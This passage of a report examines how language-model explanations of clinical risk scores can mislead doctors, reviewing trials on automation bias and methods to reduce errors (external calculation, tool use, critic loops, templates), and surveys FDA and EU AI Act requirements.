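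Part of the difference, however, comes from the benefit of correct advice, which the comparison group received. Doctors did much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but because no group worked without advice, the trial can't show how much worse wrong advice is than none.

Clinicians acted on computer errors long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated ECG readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

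Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones. Clinicians could come to trust a hospital tool in the same way after it has worked well for months.

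A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a warning helps. In it, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

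The result is encouraging, but models trained on similar data can share mistakes, so other language models may recognise planted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself. The method also wouldn't catch an unfaithful explanation of a risk score. For example, three more language models without the SHAP values would probably agree that the 86-year-old's NT-proBNP raised his risk.

### Evidence that explanations help

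Doctors don't always follow language models too readily. The specialists who used ConfiDx kept most of their wrong first diagnoses even when the model disagreed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that one kind of explanation clearly improved decisions.

Spitzer and colleagues randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases, each with a short description and a scan. One group worked without GPT-4. The other groups received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

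| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

(The ranges separate wrong diagnoses with correct explanations from those with incorrect ones. Wrong step-by-step answers never came with a correct explanation.)

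Only the improvement from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five, but radiologists who saw only the diagnosis followed about the same share of wrong diagnoses as those who also saw the reasoning.

Some of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But the team found no significant advantage when it looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That analysis leaves out many of the cases where the format could have mattered, so it too leaves open whether the format itself helped.

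The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was correct. When a step-by-step diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was wrong. A wrong explanation does no immediate harm when the diagnosis is right, but doctors using a risk tool could fail to notice that the reasons given for a score were invented, and then act on them.

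The groups found the formats about equally helpful, although the groups' accuracy differed by almost ten points. A survey like the one used for CAP would not have shown this difference.

Explanations have also helped dermatologists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

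*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also offers some reassuring evidence from real care. It compared notes written by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes written by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly, so the doctors apparently weren't just copying the chatbot's text. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with the doctors, so the comparison doesn't show what doctors would do if the chatbot gave them a wrong assessment.

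Most of these experiments test how clinicians respond to a wrong diagnosis, not to a wrong explanation of a correct one. Researchers could separate the two effects by changing the explanation and keeping the advice the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this method for ten cases. The team created false explanations by shuffling the inputs and their contributions, had experts check that none was plausible by accident, and didn't tell the clinicians that the explanations were false. Researchers could do the same with SHAP values for a risk score, although ten cases would reveal only a large effect.

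### What makes a wrong explanation hard to catch

Fluent wording may lead clinicians to follow wrong explanations, but its effect is hard to isolate. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. The skin study comes close because it compared text with a diagnosis alone, but the text also added information, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident. A direct test would give the same reasons in confident and in hesitant language.

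True details in a wrong explanation may be more dangerous than fluent writing. When the image model was wrong, GPT-4V usually described features that were ambiguous or only partly present and used them to support the wrong diagnosis. It rarely invented signs of disease. For one harmless but irregular mole, it justified a diagnosis of melanoma with the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half", which a reader who checks the photograph may well agree with.

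Correct details from a medical record can lead to a false conclusion if a single fact is missing. Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, give the example of high blood glucose, which is probably a drug effect if it follows steroid treatment, but the same value before treatment may be an early sign of diabetes. An explanation that quoted the glucose correctly but omitted the steroids would pass a check against the laboratory results.

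People also defer more to automated output when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education and AI. Explanations of risk scores mix claims that a doctor can check in seconds with claims that a doctor can't check at all. CAP's text about the 86-year-old gives his NT-proBNP as 2,424, which matches the chart. It also counts that value as a reason for higher risk, which is probably wrong about the model. A doctor who confirms the number could easily become more confident about the reason.

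Commands add a different problem because they may include no reasoning for the doctor to question. If CAP's command about the man's diuretics had been phrased as a question, it would have prompted the doctor to check whether he was taking any. None of the trials described here varied the tone of the advice while keeping its content the same, so this danger is a reasonable guess.

Reassurance can do harm if it comes before the doctor has ruled out dangerous conditions. Agent I's "No concerns" is an example, because a man with an oxygen saturation of 85% might have pneumonia or a blood clot in his lungs as well as heart failure. The two specialists who tested CAP reported no false reassurance, but their questionnaire could hardly have detected it. A list of diagnoses can have a similar effect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may look complete, so doctors stop considering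 others.

The timing of the AI's advice probably matters. In the skin study, showing the advice before physicians had made their own diagnosis increased the share of deferential physicians. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when the advice came with written explanations. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, although final accuracy was about the same in either order. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones made little difference. The two findings are compatible if early advice changes more decisions, whether the advice is right or wrong.

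Doctors also need time to find an error. Those in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the radiologists had no time limit. The trial's registration on Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, suggests that mounting mental demands may gradually make decisions worse, but the trial didn't compare different time limits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. In an emergency department, new results arrive while the doctor is reading, and other patients are waiting.

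## Ways to make the explanations more accurate

Doctors with other patients waiting will miss some errors, so developers should remove as many as they can before showing them the text. Developers can do this at each stage, from the calculations before the prompt to a check of the finished draft.

### Calculating outside the language model

Several of CAP's errors for the 86-year-old were in arithmetic, which ordinary software does reliably and with little computation. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Eleven language models had to extract the risk factors from 30 invented outpatient cases, apply SCORE2 (a European formula for ten-year cardiovascular risk) and assign each patient to one of three risk categories.

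The models extracted the traditional risk factors almost perfectly. But the best model's agreement with a committee of cardiologists on the final category was only 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When software applied the SCORE2 formula to the values the models had extracted, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. The researchers did this only for patients to whom SCORE2 applies, so some of the gain may come from leaving out harder cases.

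In *Development of an LLM Pipeline Exceeding Physician-documented Cardiovascular Risk Scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on real clinical reports from 255 patients at a German heart centre. Six language models worked out established scores for stroke, bleeding and death after heart surgery, either alone, with retrieved reference material, or in a pipeline. In the pipeline, the language model only extracted the clinical data, using guidance prepared by experts, and software calculated the score.

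| Method | Agreement with experts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Language model with retrieval | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |
| Pipeline | 0.78 | 0.89 |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The error is a root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.)

The physicians and the unaided models agreed with the experts about equally often, but the models' mistakes were much larger. Retrieval removed many of the large mistakes but didn't improve agreement much. The pipeline also had the experts' guidance, so its advantage can't all come from the calculation. The study tested scores rather than explanations, but a wrong number in an explanation is the same kind of error.

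In CAP, a program could calculate the death rate near the patient's score, its confidence interval and the costs. It should give the language model each number with a description, such as "28 of 335 test patients scoring from 0.09 up to 0.11 died within a year". The description matters because agent I copied its 7.1% correctly but then used it to answer the wrong question. In a stricter design, the language model would write a placeholder wherever a number belongs. Software would reject any draft containing a digit and fill in the placeholders in the rest.

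CAP's cost table would be wrong even with correct arithmetic, because its weights favour home care for everyone. A program could catch this fault too by checking Elkan's two conditions, each of which takes one comparison. If a table fails either condition, the tool should show no costs until somebody has corrected the weights.

Deciding what to calculate takes the most work. A wider band of "similar" scores includes more patients and gives a narrower confidence interval, but those patients are less like the one being assessed. A hospital outside western Sweden would also need death rates from its own patients.

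### Letting the language model call a calculator

Developers can't anticipate every number a doctor will want, but a language model can fetch numbers on request, as it does in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* (Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025). The prompt describes the available tools, which include risk scores, a machine-learning model with its SHAP values, and clinical guidelines. For each question, the language model chooses a tool, supplies the input and uses the result to write an answer.

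With these tools, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each answered all but one of 127 questions about cardiovascular risk correctly and without inventing anything. Without them, GPT-4 answered 44% correctly and GPT-4o 50%. On 106 questions about stroke risk, the success rates were 98% with tools and 75% without.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the models without tools could not look up some of the answers. GPT-4 alone correctly answered none of ten questions about which inputs a risk score uses, but 20 of 21 about why those inputs are included. Agent II's list of risk factors also reflects good general medical knowledge but little information about the particular risk model.

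With such a tool, the 86-year-old's doctor could ask what his score would be if his body mass index were 20 or 32 instead of the placeholder 26.5. The answer would show whether it was worth weighing and measuring him. CAP's four agents can't calculate these scores because they have no access to the prediction model.

Tools can also introduce new errors, because a language model can choose the wrong tool or enter the wrong value. Imrie and colleagues therefore added a display that shows which tool ran and with what input, but it helps only doctors who look at it.

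### Putting the missing information in the prompt

He and Martens put a table in their prompt that listed each input's name, SHAP value and description, the patient's value, and the average value in the dataset. If agent II had received the average NT-proBNP, it could have flagged the 86-year-old's value as low for a heart failure patient.

Other changes to CAP's prompts would need only clearer labels.

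| Present entry | Clearer entry |
|---|---|
| A field named "HD" | Loop diuretic prescribed in the past year: no |
| Body mass index of 26.5 | Body mass index: not measured (model used the median, 26.5) |
| NT-proBNP of 2,424 | NT-proBNP: 2,424 ng/L (upper limit of normal 400; median in this cohort 4,169) |

Inputs written in words are safer than codes because they leave the model less to interpret. For example, a small model in *NEURON* misread a zero that could have been written as "Dobutamine: not given."

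The SHAP values also need preparation. Software can add up the contributions of overlapping inputs, such as the two measures of kidney function, and write "raised" or "lowered" next to each total, so the language model doesn't have to interpret a minus sign or compare log-odds.

It is unknown how much each of these changes would help, but the high sign accuracy that Van den Bulck and colleagues found for the better models suggests that supplying SHAP values would help most. All of the changes take little effort, although developers must keep track of which values the software filled in, information that CAP's team already had.

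### Restricting what the language model may write

Agent IV gave its worst advice on matters it had no data about. Better data might fix this, but developers could also stop asking it for that advice.

Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, did this for a tool that predicts poor pain control after abdominal surgery. Its language model receives the predicted risk and each input's contribution to it. The prompt forbids new diagnoses, treatment recommendations, claims about causes and unsupported medical conclusions.

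The team checked every text by hand against the predicted risks and contributions. But the paper doesn't report how many errors they found, so readers can't tell how well the restrictions worked. It also doesn't describe a separate check for forbidden content, such as drug recommendations, which could appear even in a text that gives every number correctly.

It is also hard to separate description from interpretation. The paper's summary of one patient attributes his risk partly to "vulnerability (age, low BMI)". Age and body mass index are inputs to the risk model, but "vulnerability" is a medical interpretation of them.

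The contributions were only approximate. Wang and colleagues estimated each one by replacing an input with a random value and recording how much the prediction changed, so the estimates may not add up to the score as true SHAP values do. An explanation can match them exactly and still describe the model poorly.

Checking by hand was practical for a study of about 200 patients, but at two minutes per text, it would take about 1,400 hours for the 42,464 visits in the emergency psychiatry study. Restrictions in the prompt are easy to add, but language models don't always follow them, as CAP's generic advice shows. Restrictions also remove material that clinicians may like. The two outside specialists valued CAP's suggestions for reducing uncertainty, and a strict restriction would remove most of them.

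### Checking and correcting the draft

Software can do part of the checking. In a critic loop built by He and Martens, a program compares the draft narrative with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch in rank, direction or value to the language model that wrote it. The model then revises the draft. The loop ends when the program finds no more errors or the model has made a set number of revisions.

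About 30 of the 100 initial drafts contained an error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and checker, the number with errors fell to six after one revision and three after two. Rank accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99.0%, and sign accuracy from 95.8% to 100%. Among the 40 drafts about diabetes and stroke, the number with errors fell from 12 to one.

The best kind of feedback depended on the language model. The table shows how many of the 100 texts still had an error after two revisions.

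| Language model | Feedback names the error | Feedback also explains how to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 |

The two strongest models could find the right answer in the SHAP table themselves, and detailed instructions sometimes hindered them. One draft listed four factors in the correct order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". The feedback was to reorder the sentences and change nothing else, so Claude left the misleading phrase in.

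Some of the remaining "errors" were misreadings by the checker. When five language models voted on what a draft meant, the number of flagged texts in Claude's best result fell from three to one. Allowing nine revisions instead of two helped most models very little.

These results depend on the checker, because the same extraction step guides the revisions and counts the remaining errors. If it misses an error, the text passes and counts as a success. He and Martens examined the flagged texts by hand, but not the much larger number that passed. They cite an earlier validation in which the checker missed no errors.

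The loop also checks only ranks, directions and values. One text about a football match described a high number of fouls as "likely reflecting poor discipline". That explanation was not in the SHAP table, but the checker did not flag it. It would also miss an invented cause for a patient's low oxygen.

Each draft can need two revisions and three checks, or fifteen checks if five models vote. That takes money and time, though probably much less than having a doctor check the same text. A hospital tool would also need a rule for drafts that still fail, such as showing a plain list of the SHAP values instead.

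### Guidelines and repeated runs

Retrieving clinical guidelines can correct the medical claims in an explanation, but not what it says about the prediction model. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the pipeline that cited guidelines more often produced explanations that matched the SHAP values less well.

*HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a liver disease tool that gives its language model both SHAP values and passages from European and American guidelines. The combination is sensible, but Tokatlı reports no measurements of the generated text because the records no longer exist. The prediction model's accuracy is also doubtful. In 121 test patients, its AUROC for cirrhosis was 0.81, compared with 0.92 for FIB-4, a simple formula doctors already use. Only five patients had cirrhosis, so the comparison is very uncertain. Still, quoting a respected guideline could make a weak prediction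 look more reliable than it is.

Running the same prompt several times works against a different kind of error. Suppose a language model makes a particular mistake in 20% of its runs. If the tool runs the prompt five times and keeps only statements that appear in at least three drafts, the mistake survives about 6% of the time:

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

But a mistake that occurs in 90% of runs remains 99% of the time. Repetition therefore removes random slips but not systematic errors, such as calling an NT-proBNP of 2,424 a reason for a higher score. It also costs at least five times as much, and somebody has to decide when two differently worded sentences mean the same thing.

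### Does the tool need a language model?

A fixed template avoids many of these problems. It is a set of sentences with gaps that software fills from the patient's record and the SHAP table. For the example patient with a predicted risk of 34%, it could produce this:

> The model estimates her risk at 34%, compared with an average of 22%. Her age (84) raised the estimate most, followed by her oxygen saturation (89%). Her albumin (38 g/L) and obesity lowered the estimate.

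The ranks, directions and values are all correct. The text contains no invented causes, costs almost nothing to produce and is the same every time. Developers can also test every sentence before a doctor sees any of them, which is impossible with free text.

None of the studies of explanation tools described here compares a language model with a well-written template. *NEURON* comes closest, but it compares its narratives with plain SHAP text. The narratives made more sense and were more useful than that text, but a good template might make up much of the difference.

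A language model does have some advantages, because it can extract facts from free-text notes, group related findings naturally and answer follow-up questions. Imrie and colleagues list eleven typical questions clinicians have about a risk score and note that existing interfaces answer only one, what the patient's risk is. However, several of the others, such as how researchers validated the score, have the same answer for every patient, so a help page could answer them.

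Developers could also simplify the prediction model itself. In their review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (2026), Wang, Song and Wang cite several studies in which a form of logistic regression matched more complex models or came close. They also found no prospective trial showing that adding explanations to predictions improves patients' outcomes. The main reason to use a language model is therefore convenience. A reasonable design would show the template first and use a language model with access to tools for questions the template doesn't answer.

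### A corrected explanation for the 86-year-old

The published figures support only a short explanation of this man's score:

> The model predicts a 10% risk of death within one year, which is below the 24% threshold, so the label is low risk. Of 335 test patients scoring 0.09 to 0.11, 28 died within a year (8%; 95% confidence interval 6% to 12%). His oxygen saturation of 85% is far below that of most patients in the data, so this rate may not apply to him. His record has no body mass index, so the model used the median, 26.5. The reasons for this score are not available.

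This assumes that the 0.1 in the prompts is right and the 0.010 in the paper's table is a mistake. The text leaves out the costs because the weights behind them are faulty, and it doesn't recommend home or hospital care. It still advises the doctor to take the low oxygen seriously whatever the label, and to measure the man's height and weight.

The last sentence is unsatisfying, and only the CAP team can improve it, by calculating the man's SHAP values. The sentence could then list the inputs that raised and lowered his score most. A template could produce every sentence here, including the warning about oxygen, if software flagged any value far outside the usual range.

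### What regulators require

In the United States, the quality of an explanation can affect whether a tool counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced a 6 January version, which had replaced the 2022 guidance, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

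The FDA (2026) recommends meeting the criterion by describing in plain language the tool's purpose and inputs, how it works, the data behind it and its validation results. It also recommends that the output flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values for the clinician. The corrected explanation does this for the man's body mass index and oxygen.

A well-written explanation can't satisfy the criterion in an emergency, because the FDA considers clinicians making critical, time-sensitive decisions unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also notes that urgency increases automation bias. Some emergency department and intensive care tools will therefore count as devices however good their explanations are.

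The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for, for example, software that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant to support planning. It does intend to oversee software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate action. CAP's one-year prediction is more like the first example, but CAP also recommends either home or hospital care. Under another of the four criteria, software that gives a specific treatment directive loses the exemption, although the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. It would be hard to argue that only one option is appropriate when the choice depends so much on the patient's wishes and circumstances.

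The guidance is not binding, and its recommendations for independent review don't include comparing AI-written text with the prediction model. This is a serious omission for explanation tools because, if the AI invents a reason for a score, even a doctor who reviews that reason carefully has not reviewed the score's actual basis.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to a system's risk. A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users such as hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also test these systems against measures and thresholds defined in advance, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*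 (2026). For an explanation tool, one threshold could be the highest acceptable rate of errors about whether a factor raises or lowers the risk score.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. Separate transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. They mainly require disclosing that a person is dealing with AI or AI-generated content, which doesn't make an explanation correct.

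The requirements for medical devices may still change before 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) allows the European Commission to limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, so a company planning to sell a tool like CAP can't yet know which of the Act's requirements it will have to meet.
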